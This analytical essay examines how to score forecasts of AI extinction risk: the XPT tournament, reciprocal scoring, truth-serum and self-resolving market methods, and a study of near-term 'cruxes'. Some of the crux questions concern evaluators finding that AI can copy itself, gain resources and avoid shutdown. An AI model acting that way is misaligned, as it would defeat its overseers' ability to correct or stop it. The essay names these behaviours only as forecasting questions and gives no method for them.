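Even a forecaster with an excellent record on AI may have no special skill at forecasting extinction. Nardo (2026), a member of the community that predicted AI progress best, argues this in *Forecasting alpha is running out*. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, forecast the following five years. He correctly expected chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves as they reason, then agents. He also expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps, neither of which happened as he described. The technical forecasts in *AI 2027* have also roughly held up, but China did not centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026 as the scenario predicted.

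Nardo attributes the technical successes largely to extending steady trends, even when the results sounded like science fiction. Forecasters have no such trend to extend when predicting how governments will respond to a dangerous model or whether the United States and China will negotiate, and the risk of extinction may depend on both.

Skill can also fail to carry over in the other direction. Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because techniques that work well in other fields have repeatedly led forecasters to underestimate it. AI systems specialised for forecasting now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but they have also failed to predict some developments in AI. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that, across about a million resolved questions, forecasts generally matched how often events happened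 but were systematically biased on some highly consequential subjects. Good average accuracy across many subjects can therefore hide a consistent error in the subject of interest.

This objection applies equally to both groups in the XPT. The experts can't use their lead on MATH and MMLU to establish their 3% estimate, nor can the superforecasters use their record in geopolitics to establish their estimate of 0.38%.

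### The questions that resolve in 2030

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%, so a "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1. Either answer would again be evidence mainly about the speed of AI progress.

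Other questions cover the date of the first publicly known advanced AI, US spending on computer research, global temperature, the cost of green hydrogen, carbon capture and the share of electricity from solar and wind power. Some concern disasters, including the use of nuclear weapons and public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths. Both groups expected about two such emergencies by 2030, so the outcome will give little evidence about which group is more accurate.

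The institute can then check whether people who forecast well over two or three years also do so over five to eight, and whether the best medium-run forecasters have distinctive views on extinction. The economic questions about how many people in rich countries are in the labour force and how much of US GDP comes from software and information services may be especially useful for AI. If AI is very capable by 2030 but those figures have barely moved, the superforecasters who expected society to absorb it gradually will have been right about something closer to their reasons for giving a low estimate.

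## Experiments in scoring forecasters against one another

The XPT's organisers used reciprocal scoring for their long-run questions because it scores forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' answers, which can be checked without waiting until 2100. Karger, Monrad and colleagues described and tested the method in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), the year before the tournament.

An organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and splits them into two panels that can't communicate. Both panels get the same question, such as how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each forecaster predicts the median of the other panel's forecasts, and the prize gets smaller as the squared distance between the prediction and that median grows. The organiser can pay the prizes within days. The median prediction then serves as an estimate of the actual outcome.

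The economist John Maynard Keynes described a similar game in 1936, in which newspaper readers try to pick the faces that other readers will find prettiest. He was criticizing stock markets, where investors try to guess one another's opinions instead of companies' prospects. Reciprocal scoring works only if trying to guess other forecasters' opinions leads people to think about pandemics themselves.

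### Anna, Bob and Charlie

Karger and colleagues give an example in which three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, must each submit a death toll from pandemics without knowing the others' answers. They can answer zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a large prize if all three answers match and nothing otherwise.

All three answering 500 million is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing only their own answer. All three answering 100 million is also an equilibrium, as is all three answering zero. They keep more money in the equilibria that don't require modelling. If the modelling costs each of them $30 in time and the prize is $100, each keeps $100 by answering zero and $70 by doing the work.

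Two assumptions remove the lazy equilibria. One is that Anna works hard whatever the others do, and that Bob and Charlie know someone in the group does, even if they don't know who. The other is that everyone expects serious work to lead to the same answer. Bob and Charlie then can't win by answering zero or 100 million, because Anna won't match them. As long as the prize is worth the effort, the only equilibrium left is 500 million.

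Under these assumptions, everyone does the work and agrees, but 500 million could still be wrong. If all careful forecasters rely on the same epidemiological model and it is wrong by a factor of ten, all three still collect the prize.

### A model with unbiased signals

A more general model in the same paper lets forecasters choose how hard to work. Each gets a private estimate, or signal, that is centred on the truth and varies less around it the harder they work. They care somewhat about being right, and the prize makes them also care about being close to everyone else's average. A forecaster's signal is their best guess of the truth, and also of the average, because the other signals are centred on the truth too. They therefore do best by reporting it, and a bigger prize makes them work harder.

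This depends on the signals being unbiased. If a forecaster believes one number and expects the others to average a different one, then in the same model they report an average of the two, weighted by how much they care about the truth and the prize. A forecaster who believes the risk of AI extinction is 3% and expects the other panel to say 0.38% would report 1.7% if they cared equally about both, and 0.64% if they cared nine times as much about the prize. A bigger prize therefore increases conformity as well as effort.

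The problem is worse if everyone's signals are biased in the same direction and nobody notices. All the forecasters then report honestly, the two panels agree, and the scores look excellent, but the answer is wrong by the full amount of the shared bias.

### Ten ordinary questions

Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked. In early June 2021 they recruited people online to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including the price of oil, the S&P 500 share index, COVID-19 cases in New York, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes worldwide. After exclusions for reasons such as failed attention checks, 1,284 people remained. For each quantity they gave a best guess (the 50th percentile) and four other percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th.

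The researchers randomly assigned these people to three groups. They told one group that its forecasts would be scored against the real outcomes with a Brier score, and another that its forecasts would be scored on how close they were to those of a panel of superforecasters. In both groups, the five best forecasters won $100. The control group had a lottery for the same prizes, so accuracy didn't affect its members' chances of winning. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions.

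The table gives median errors in standard deviations of the control group's errors. Lower is better, and zero is the control group's average.

| Group | People | Error of best guess | Error across all five percentiles | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

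On best guesses, the reciprocal group clearly beat the control group (p = 0.001), and the researchers found no significant difference between it and the Brier group (p = 0.40). Going by the standard errors, reciprocal scoring could still be worse than Brier scoring by up to about 0.15, which is most of the 0.19 by which the Brier group beat the control group.

Across all five percentiles, the reciprocal group did worse than the Brier group (p = 0.03). This measure isn't suited to judging forecasts of tail risks, even though the outer percentiles describe unlikely outcomes. It adds up the squared distance between each percentile and the outcome, so someone who expects 80 degrees does best by answering 80 for all five. It therefore rewards narrow ranges whether or not they are justified. The reciprocal group's typical range was wider than the Brier group's on eight of the ten questions and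 the same on the other two, which could explain at least part of the difference.

A more serious limitation is that the experiment didn't test the hardest part of the method, in which two panels each try to match only the other's forecasts. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of ways to score unverifiable answers, describes the set-up as closer to proxy scoring, in which an organiser compares forecasts with a trusted stand-in for the truth. The superforecasters were competing for prizes based on real outcomes, not trying to guess anyone's opinion. The instructions gave the reciprocal group the impression that superforecasters would be predicting one another, but also stated that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. The study is still good evidence that people try about as hard to match a respected panel as to match reality.

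### Two panels and a pandemic

A smaller study did use two panels. In August 2020, about two dozen forecasters with excellent records spent two weeks predicting how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, and how 11 policies and two combinations of them would change the toll. The researchers paid each forecaster according to how close their predictions were to the other panel's medians. The panels ranked the policies in much the same order. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.83 for 2020 and 0.85 for 2021.

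Later research supported parts of the ranking, such as the small benefit of banning gatherings of more than 50 people. It gave less support to the forecasters' favourite single policy, a three-week stay-at-home order, though they had in mind a stricter order than most governments imposed.

The forecasts of total deaths are more revealing because they can be checked against the actual toll. The forecasters' median for 2020 was 280,000, and the toll was just under 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000, and the median forecaster gave only a 5% chance that deaths would exceed 300,000. The country had recorded nearly 317,000 by 29 September. With forecasters scored against one another, anyone who had foreseen that toll would have earned less on the question than someone who said 110,000. One surprise in one pandemic can't establish how often such panels fail together, but it shows that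 agreement among forecasters doesn't guarantee accuracy.

In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said that they had always reported their true beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes departed from them, by only 15% on average. Four of the 19 had suspected the other panel of bias, and seven had thought that their own panel's median, even if inaccurate, was a good guide to the other panel's. A 15% adjustment hardly matters for ranking policies. But forecasters might adjust much more on AI extinction, where they may expect the other panel's answer to be eight times their own.

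Neither study included a rare or unprecedented event. In June 2021 anyone could look up the previous week's oil price, and by August 2020 the forecasters had months of pandemic data.

### Who predicted the other participants best

The XPT did include such events. It also used reciprocal scoring, which let the organisers measure intersubjective accuracy, or how well participants predicted other forecasters' answers rather than actual outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants with higher intersubjective accuracy gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source.

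*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes the tournament's estimates of the risk of human extinction from any cause by 2100. Among superforecasters, the 20% who best predicted others' forecasts put the risk at 0.4%, while the 20% who predicted them worst put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper counts this in favour of the lower estimates, because people who can predict their opponents' forecasts have plausibly understood their arguments. The pattern also fits Karger and colleagues' finding that the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's forecasts.

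But the pattern could arise even if the high estimates were right. Suppose everyone assumes that others share their estimate, and the group's median is 1%. Someone whose estimate is 0.01% misses the median by 0.99 percentage points, and someone whose estimate is 30% misses it by 29. Nobody below the median can miss by more than one point, so the worst predictors of the median will have high estimates, whatever the real danger is. The effect depends on measuring misses in percentage points. Measured as ratios, 0.01% would be the worse miss, because it is off by a factor of 100 while 30% is off by a factor of 30.

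If general forecasting skill explained why people with high intersubjective accuracy gave low estimates, then people who did well at predicting real outcomes should have given low estimates too. The Forecasting Research Institute found no such link on the XPT's resolved questions, although its analysis could have missed a moderate one. So far, accuracy has gone with low estimates only when it was measured against other people's opinions.

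The groups also disagree when only their best predictors are compared. The most perceptive experts put the probability of extinction almost three times as high as the most perceptive superforecasters did.

There is decent evidence that intersubjective accuracy identifies good forecasters of ordinary events. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, an article about a short test of forecasting talent, describes such scoring as almost as effective as scoring people against results. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues call it a "silver-standard" measure and advise treating it warily. They would trust it only where it makes estimates less erratic, reduces systematic error or predicts things that organisers can check. For extinction by 2100, only the first of these is easy to test, and passing that test would not show that a panel's estimates are correct.

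### Can better design fix it?

The designers anticipated the objection that forecasters might share a bias. Their answer is to choose forecasters with strong records, since superforecasters have been well calibrated on a wide range of questions and nobody gains by assuming they are biased. This is convincing for oil prices, but for AI extinction it assumes what the tournament was supposed to find out, because those records come from questions that were not about rare events or AI. Superforecasters and experts later erred in the same direction on AI benchmarks, and a forecaster who had expected much faster progress would have lost points for disagreeing with them.

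Private information is a harder problem. Suppose everyone agrees that a disaster has a 1% chance of happening, and each forecaster then reads one confidential report. Half of the reports would be alarming if the disaster were coming, and a tenth if it weren't. A forecaster who reads an alarming report should raise their estimate to 4.8%. But they should expect only about 12% of the other panel to have read one, which would put that panel's average forecast at about 1.1%. So to score well against that average, they should say 1.1%. If all the forecasters expect each other to reason this way, their forecasts settle at 1% and the reports have no effect. The model with unbiased signals avoids this only because its forecasters start with no shared opinion.

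Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each person has an independent 10% chance of discovering a fact, a team of 50 has only a 0.5% chance of missing it, so anyone who knows the fact can assume the other team does too. With a 1% chance per person, however, the other team would miss it 61% of the time. Sharing also works better for facts than for judgement. An AI researcher's sense of how a system might fail may be lost when it is written down for a panel of generalists.

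Forecasters can copy published forecasts instead of making their own. The newsletter post *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains reciprocal scoring with the idea of a Schelling point, an answer that people choose when they have to coordinate without talking. If all the teams expect one another to strive for accuracy, the most accurate answer becomes the Schelling point. That is plausible when no other answer stands out, but the XPT's 0.38% now does. A superforecaster on a new panel could simply copy it and would probably score well. Organisers can make copying less attractive by asking about quantities for which nobody has published a forecast, or by having outside judges reward the written reasoning, as Karger and colleagues suggest. They also propose keeping team membership anonymous, so that friends on opposite panels can't agree on their answers in advance.

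The assumption that careful work leads everyone to the same answer is false when two camps persist. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that sceptics dominate the other panel, giving a median of 0.38%, and a 40% chance that worried people do, giving a median of 3%. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is 1.4%, which neither camp believes. The score then mostly rewards knowing who is on the panel.

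The XPT avoided this problem by asking people to predict the superforecasters' and the experts' forecasts separately. Other researchers have proposed a similar test for American debates about China. They identified four schools of thought and argued that the best forecasters would be those who could predict all four. This is a fair test of whether people understand views they reject, but someone could get a perfect score by predicting 0.38% for one group and 3% for the other without knowing which group is right.

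### Paying for surprisingly common answers

Economists and computer scientists have designed other ways to score answers that nobody can check. In Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, respondents give their own answer and predict the share of people who will give each answer. They earn more for accurate predictions and for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than the respondents collectively predicted. Suppose a large panel predicts that 20% of its members will say the risk of AI extinction is above 1%, and 30% do. Those 30% earn the logarithm of 30/20, or 0.41, for their answer, and the rest earn the logarithm of 70/80, or −0.13.

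This encourages honesty because a person's own view is slight evidence of how common that view is. Someone who thinks the risk is above 1% should expect that answer to be more popular than other people predict, and so should expect the honest answer to score highest.

The argument requires everyone to start from the same beliefs about how opinion is distributed. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which uses the truth serum as a reward in training language models, states the condition formally. Respondents must share one prior over the distribution of answers, and each must then receive an independent private signal drawn from that distribution. The XPT's participants probably didn't meet this condition, given how far the most worried people overestimated everyone else's worry. Suppose 30% of a panel hold the high view, the sceptics predict that share correctly,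 and the worried people predict 50%. The high answer is then less common than the panel predicted, so it scores −0.15 while the low answer scores +0.10, even though everyone has been honest.

In the XPT, the experts seem to have believed their estimate of 3%, and the superforecasters theirs of 0.38%. A scoring method that ensured honest answers would have produced the same two numbers.

### Markets that settle themselves

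A market can avoid some of the trouble with private information by letting forecasters see one another's answers. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, describe a market in which forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability. At 5%, it would last 20 forecasts on average. The final forecast is then used in place of the outcome. The last few people receive a flat fee, and everyone else earns a log score for how much closer they moved the market to the final forecast.

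The last forecaster has seen everything that came before and so should know more than any earlier forecaster, which makes the final forecast a reasonable proxy for the truth. Scoring against it also removes the reward for laziness, because a group that keeps repeating the same number never improves on it and earns nothing.

An expert who raised the market's forecast of AI extinction from 0.38% to 3% would gain 0.036 if the final forecast was 3%, but lose 0.019 if a superforecaster went last and returned it to 0.38%. In theory, the superforecaster would treat the expert's move as evidence and revise their own view, so this reversal shouldn't happen. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium if forecasters are rational, share a prior, know both of these things about one another, and have information that is independent given the outcome. Experts who all took their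 estimates from the same book would violate the last condition, and two groups that barely changed their estimates after months of argument don't behave like people with a shared prior.

Srinivasan and colleagues can fairly reply that ordinary prediction markets need almost the same assumptions. But if traders in an election market share a mistake, the vote count reveals it, and anyone who bet against them gets paid. A self-resolving market has no such check, so a shared mistake can last until the market closes, and the traders who made it can profit.

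Few experiments have tested methods of this kind. In *The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting*, Mandal, Radanović and Parkes recruited many online workers to test whether scores based on other people's forecasts could keep forecasters engaged while they waited for outcomes. Srinivasan and colleagues cite this experiment, Study 1 of reciprocal scoring and others, and describe the overall results as mixed and dependent on design details.

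Most of the newer work concerns AI models instead of human forecasters. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) scores a model's answer by how much it helps another model predict the remaining models' answers, and proves that honest answering is an equilibrium. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) reports a failed method from AI-assisted economics research, which tried to elicit honest grades by scoring each grader on a quantity constructed to be independent of what the grader had observed. An internal reviewer rejected the method because such a score can't reward honesty. Scoring forecasts of extinction from AI could have the same problem. If AI experts know something that superforecasters ignore, the superforecasters' answers won't depend on it, so a score based on those answers won't reward the experts for knowing it.

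## Studies that look for near-term events on which the two sides disagree

Two people who disagree about the risk of extinction from AI may also disagree about whether some event will happen within a few years. Researchers call that event a crux if its occurrence would change a person's estimate of the long-run risk. A tournament can score forecasts of the crux, and so test at least part of the disagreement.

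In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute followed up the XPT by bringing together 22 people who disagreed about AI to look for cruxes. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, call the project an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents first show that they can describe each other's views fairly, then try to agree on what evidence would change their minds. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of AI extinction below 1% in the XPT. The other 11 were AI safety researchers and generalists who were concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, had recommended some of them.

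The participants forecast whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people, or almost no world economy, for at least a million years. Organisers could not confirm that a collapse met this definition until a million years had passed.

### Eight weeks of argument

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of those six attributed the change to the attention that politicians and the public had started paying to AI after the release of GPT-4, not to anything the sceptics had told them. At the end, the highest estimate among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%.

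Misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle. Each participant had a video call with an opponent every two weeks and had to summarise the opponent's position. In a final survey, each group's summaries of the other side's best arguments closely matched what the other side had written.

Researchers in other fields who have tried adversarial collaboration don't often report changing their minds completely either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% of them said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of those researchers had run new studies together, while the participants in the AI project mostly had each other's arguments to consider.

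### Proposing and ranking the cruxes

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned 33 of the most promising into questions that each person spent about ten minutes on, and gave four questions about an hour each. All but one would resolve by about 2030. For every question, participants estimated the chance that the event would happen and, as a conditional forecast, the chance of existential catastrophe if it did. The organisers used participants' other answers to calculate the risk if the event didn't happen.

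They then ranked the questions by how much each person could expect to learn from the answer. In their example, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and gives a 35% chance to some alarming AI behaviour by 2030. If the behaviour occurs, she will raise her estimate of the risk to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. Learning whether it occurs would improve her expected log score on the catastrophe question by about 0.010, which is about 2% of the 0.50 improvement she would get from knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. A crux with that value would have been one of the better ones for the concerned group.

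The table gives median answers for some of the strongest cruxes, plus one about mathematics. Each number is a separate median and may come from a different person, so the numbers in a row don't have to average out.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: sceptics | Chance: concerned | Sceptics' risk if yes / no | Concerned group's risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1% / 0.10% | 25% / 22.8% |
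| Computing power needed for a top AI result falls 100-fold in a month | 2% | 15% | 0.30% / 0.10% | 32% / 23.1% |
| XPT superforecasters' median for AI extinction reaches 5% | 5% | 30% | 1% / 0.02% | 28% / 16.7% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 20% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 6% / 32.4% |
| Major powers are officially at war for a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 40% / 18.9% |
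| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematics problems | 20% | 10% | 0.12% / 0.10% | 20% / 23.8% |

Among questions resolving by 2030, each group would learn most from whether people it already trusted changed their minds. For the sceptics these were other superforecasters, and for the concerned group they were safety researchers. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated a change of mind as a sign that new evidence had appeared. This is reasonable, but it means that each group's best crux was a question about other people's opinions.

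Some popular topics turned out to be useless as cruxes. The median person in each group would learn nothing about existential risk from finding out whether US economic growth averaged 4% a year, or whether the US government required companies to test AI systems before release.

With only 11 people in each group, much of the ranking is noise. Ten-minute forecasts can also change substantially with more thought. One question was about two AI-caused disasters, the second larger than the first. When the concerned participants answered quickly, their median estimate of the risk if this happened was 37%. After an hour's thought it was 17%, so the same event went from raising their estimate of the risk to lowering it.

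### The most a crux can do

Part of the reason nobody found a stronger crux is arithmetic. A coherent person's estimate today is an average over the futures in which the crux happens and those in which it doesn't:

P(catastrophe) = P(crux) × P(catastrophe if crux) + P(no crux) × P(catastrophe if no crux)

The last term can't be less than zero. Dropping it and rearranging gives a limit:

P(catastrophe if crux) ≤ P(catastrophe) / P(crux)

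A sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.12% and the chance of an event at 10% can therefore rise to at most 1.2% if the event happens. Only an event that the sceptic considered very unlikely could raise the estimate to the concerned group's 20%. The sceptic must have given that event a chance of no more than 0.12/20, or 0.6%, and at 0.6% must also have believed that catastrophe was impossible without it.

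Forecasters can easily break this rule by accident. The sceptic who puts AI extinction at one in a million and the cyberattack on the US power grid at 1% might say that the attack would raise their estimate of extinction to one in a thousand, which is ten times the limit. A tenfold increase would be coherent but would take them only to one in 100,000. If they insist on one in a thousand, they can't also believe one in a million today, because 1% of one in a thousand is already ten times that.

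One sceptic in the study caught a mistake of this kind in their own forecast. They had put the risk at one in 100 million, then estimated a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would change that forecast, almost certainly upwards. The sceptic realised that the current forecast was therefore too low and multiplied it by ten.

The concerned group's estimates could change more. Someone at 20% could fall to 0.12% after an event they had thought 80% likely, but only if they were sure of catastrophe in the other 20% of futures. No event the group thought likely had an effect like this. Its members gave mandatory testing in the US an 80% chance, and their median estimate of the risk was 21% with or without it.

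### Closing about 5% of the gap

The organisers also calculated how much each crux would change the disagreement within each of the 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The first crux in the table brought the typical pair closest together. It is whether METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

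Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of "yes" | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

A "yes" would widen the gap between their forecasts, and a "no" would narrow it because Yael would worry less. The researchers combined the two forecasts of the crux into a 22% chance of "yes". Weighting the gaps by that chance gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, about 5% smaller than today's. The researchers report a reduction of 5.35%, or about 1.2 points, which differs because they measured disagreement with log scores.

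Even this small convergence depends on whose forecast of the crux is right. If Yael's 31.5% is right, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because a coherent person can't expect their own estimate to move in a particular direction. If Blake's 15% is right, the expected gap shrinks to 20.9 points, so Blake can expect Yael's estimate to move slightly closer to Blake's.

Other cruxes would widen the disagreement. The strongest of these was whether three of five named safety researchers would halve their risk estimates. A participant called Riley, who started at 30%, would drop to 15% if they did and rise to 33.8% if they didn't. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question wouldn't change their estimates either way. The researchers probably won't lower their estimates that much, so the most likely result is that people like Riley become more worried and the sceptics don't change their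 minds.

### What a resolved crux scores

Riley gave the METR question a 55% chance of "yes", while a sceptic called Flint gave it 1%. A "yes" would favour Riley's forecast by 55 to 1, which is stronger evidence than a tournament usually gets from one question. Riley would then put the risk of catastrophe at 35% and Flint at 1.3%. They would be further apart than they are now, and the tournament would still not have scored either estimate of the risk.

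When a crux resolves, organisers can therefore score the forecasts of it, but not the link between it and catastrophe. In 2030, they could ask Riley and Flint for new estimates and check whether the estimates had changed as the two said they would. That would test their consistency, but they could be consistent even if the link didn't exist.

Even the consistency is somewhat doubtful. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet several lowered their estimates during the study because governments had begun to take AI seriously. People may also picture different events from the same question. When asked about an AI that resists being shut down, a concerned forecaster may imagine it defying a government, while a sceptic imagines a technicality in a laboratory test. Both could then react the same way to the actual event, even if they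 had predicted different reactions.

Some questions are useful for scoring forecasters even though they are not cruxes. For example, the concerned group gave mandatory testing in the US an 80% chance, while the sceptics gave it 10%. A "yes" would favour the concerned group by 8 to 1 and a "no" would favour the sceptics by 4.5 to 1, so either result would be good evidence about which group better understands American politics.

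### Scoring an argument step by step

Conditional trees extend the idea to several events, putting them in order of time and asking for the chance of each one given those before it. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger and colleagues, starts with a simpler cluster of early-warning questions. Experts choose signs that are closely related to the long-run outcome but not to one another, so that each adds new information. The Forecasting Research Institute has worked with AI experts on a tree meant to be as informative as possible about AI risk.

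Suppose an argument for catastrophe has three steps, and two people give these forecasts for them.

| Step | Concerned | Sceptic | When a tournament can score it |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2028, evaluators find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 40% | 4% | Always |
| If so, AI causes a disaster that kills 10,000 people by 2030 | 20% | 20% | Only if the first step happens |
| If so, AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 50% | 5% | Not in time to be useful |
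| All three | 4% | 0.04% | |

The two forecasters' estimates for the whole path differ by a factor of 100, because they differ tenfold on the first step of the tree and tenfold on the last. They agree on the middle step. If the first two events happen, the results will favour the concerned forecaster by 10 to 1, but the two will still disagree about whether the last step has a 50% or a 5% chance. If the first event doesn't happen, the organisers cancel the second question. This preserves the incentive to forecast honestly, because a conditional forecast is scored only if its condition is met.

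Looking for near-term events on which the two sides disagree improves on a single estimate for 2100, because it shows which steps of an argument can be tested. A full tree of questions also needs branches for catastrophes that arrive without these warnings. The last branch always runs to 2100, so near-term results can't count against someone who moves all their disagreement there.

A tree of conditional questions is less informative when its early events are rare, because a forecast that depends on an event can be scored only if that event happens. If each event has a 1% chance, organisers would need about a hundred such questions to expect to score one of these forecasts.

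### Different clocks and different worldviews

Much of the disagreement in the 2023 study was about what happens after 2030. The two groups largely agreed about how capable AI would become. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking tasks in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

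The organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or very low human well-being.

| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted the last row, where the sceptics look much less sceptical. Several of them had already said that their estimates for this century were worryingly high. The agreement comes partly from the wider definition, though, and nobody has a track record at forecasting the year 3000. It does suggest that many sceptics have more doubts about when AI would become dangerous than about whether it would, and events by 2030 can't disprove a timeline that runs to 2450.

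Participants disagreed about whether a year before 2070 in which the world economy grew by more than 15% would make catastrophe more likely. Ten of the 22 thought it would, eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw such growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as proof that people had learned to control it, so both sides could explain the growth if it happened.

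Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to worldviews that have little to do with AI. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, while the concerned group started from what has happened to other large animals when humans arrived. Each side thought the other's claim was extraordinary, so each asked the other for extraordinary evidence.

An estimate of extinction risk can depend on which outcome the forecaster breaks into steps. One participant observed that sceptics tend to list everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned people list everything that must go right for it to survive. If extinction takes five steps with a 30% chance each, the risk is 0.24%. If survival takes five steps with an 80% chance each, the risk is 67%. The steps may sound plausible in both calculations.

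*Why They Disagree*, an analysis of podcast debates about AI, suggests the same conclusion. It separates the arguments of "doomers" and "boomers" into definitions, facts, causes and morals, and traces the dispute over existential risk to different beliefs about causes. Near-term events can settle disputes about facts fairly quickly, but disputes about causes take longer because people with different theories can interpret the same event differently.

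### The cruxes that have already moved

The mathematics question is probably the first to have an answer. It was whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving the Collatz conjecture, any open problem on David Hilbert's 1900 list, or any Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution of September 2026 should be enough for a "yes", though a panel of judges makes that decision in the study. The solution came decades before the AI researchers in the survey Todd cites had expected one on that scale.

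The sceptics had given this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%, so a "yes" from the panel would favour the sceptics' forecasts by 2 to 1. It would count slightly against the pattern in the XPT, where superforecasters did worse than experts on AI and mathematics, but one ten-minute forecast is weak evidence. The question was almost useless as a crux, because the answer would barely change either group's estimate of the risk. Going by their answers in 2023, the concerned group's median would be a little lower after a "yes" than after a "no", and the sceptics' median would be 0.12% after a "yes" and 0.10% after a "no".

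Another question asked whether AI would forecast more accurately than a team of ten superforecasters in 2030. The concerned group put the probability at 33% and the sceptics at 19%. Specialised AI systems already match or beat the best individuals on ordinary forecasting questions, so "yes" looks much more likely than it did. Superforecasters also now expect advanced AI sooner than they did, but the crux about their views resolves "yes" only if their median estimate of extinction risk reaches 5%.

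The METR question can resolve "yes" as soon as evaluators reach that conclusion, but it can't resolve "no" until the end of 2030. Most of the convergence the researchers expected from the question depends on a "no".

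## Experiments on how people state very small probabilities

Scoring an estimate of AI catastrophe makes sense only if the number is a fairly stable record of what the forecaster believes. Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that most evidence about how to forecast comes from questions whose true answers lie between 20% and 80%. The XPT's organisers had little guidance on how to ask about much smaller probabilities. A survey of the public that they ran for comparison suggests that how a question is asked can greatly change the answers.

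### From 2% to one in 30 million

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates about the same risks as the tournament's participants. It recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The graduates' median estimate of the probability of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 2%, compared with 0.38% for the superforecasters and 3% for the experts.

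In a follow-up survey, the institute showed people from the same sample the known probabilities of ten events, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then estimated each risk to humanity by filling in the X in "1 in X".

| Median estimate by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", with examples | Size of the drop |
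|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Extinction from AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

For AI, that is the difference between 160 million expected deaths and about 270.

The lower answers aren't clearly more accurate. Superforecasters and experts in the XPT both put extinction from natural causes alone at about 1 in 25,000, which is 600 times the public's new figure for all causes together. But the public's view of AI's share of the danger hardly changed, with the AI median at 40% of the total in the first survey and 50% in the second. Respondents seem to have had a fairly steady idea of how AI compared with other threats but very little idea of how likely any of them was.

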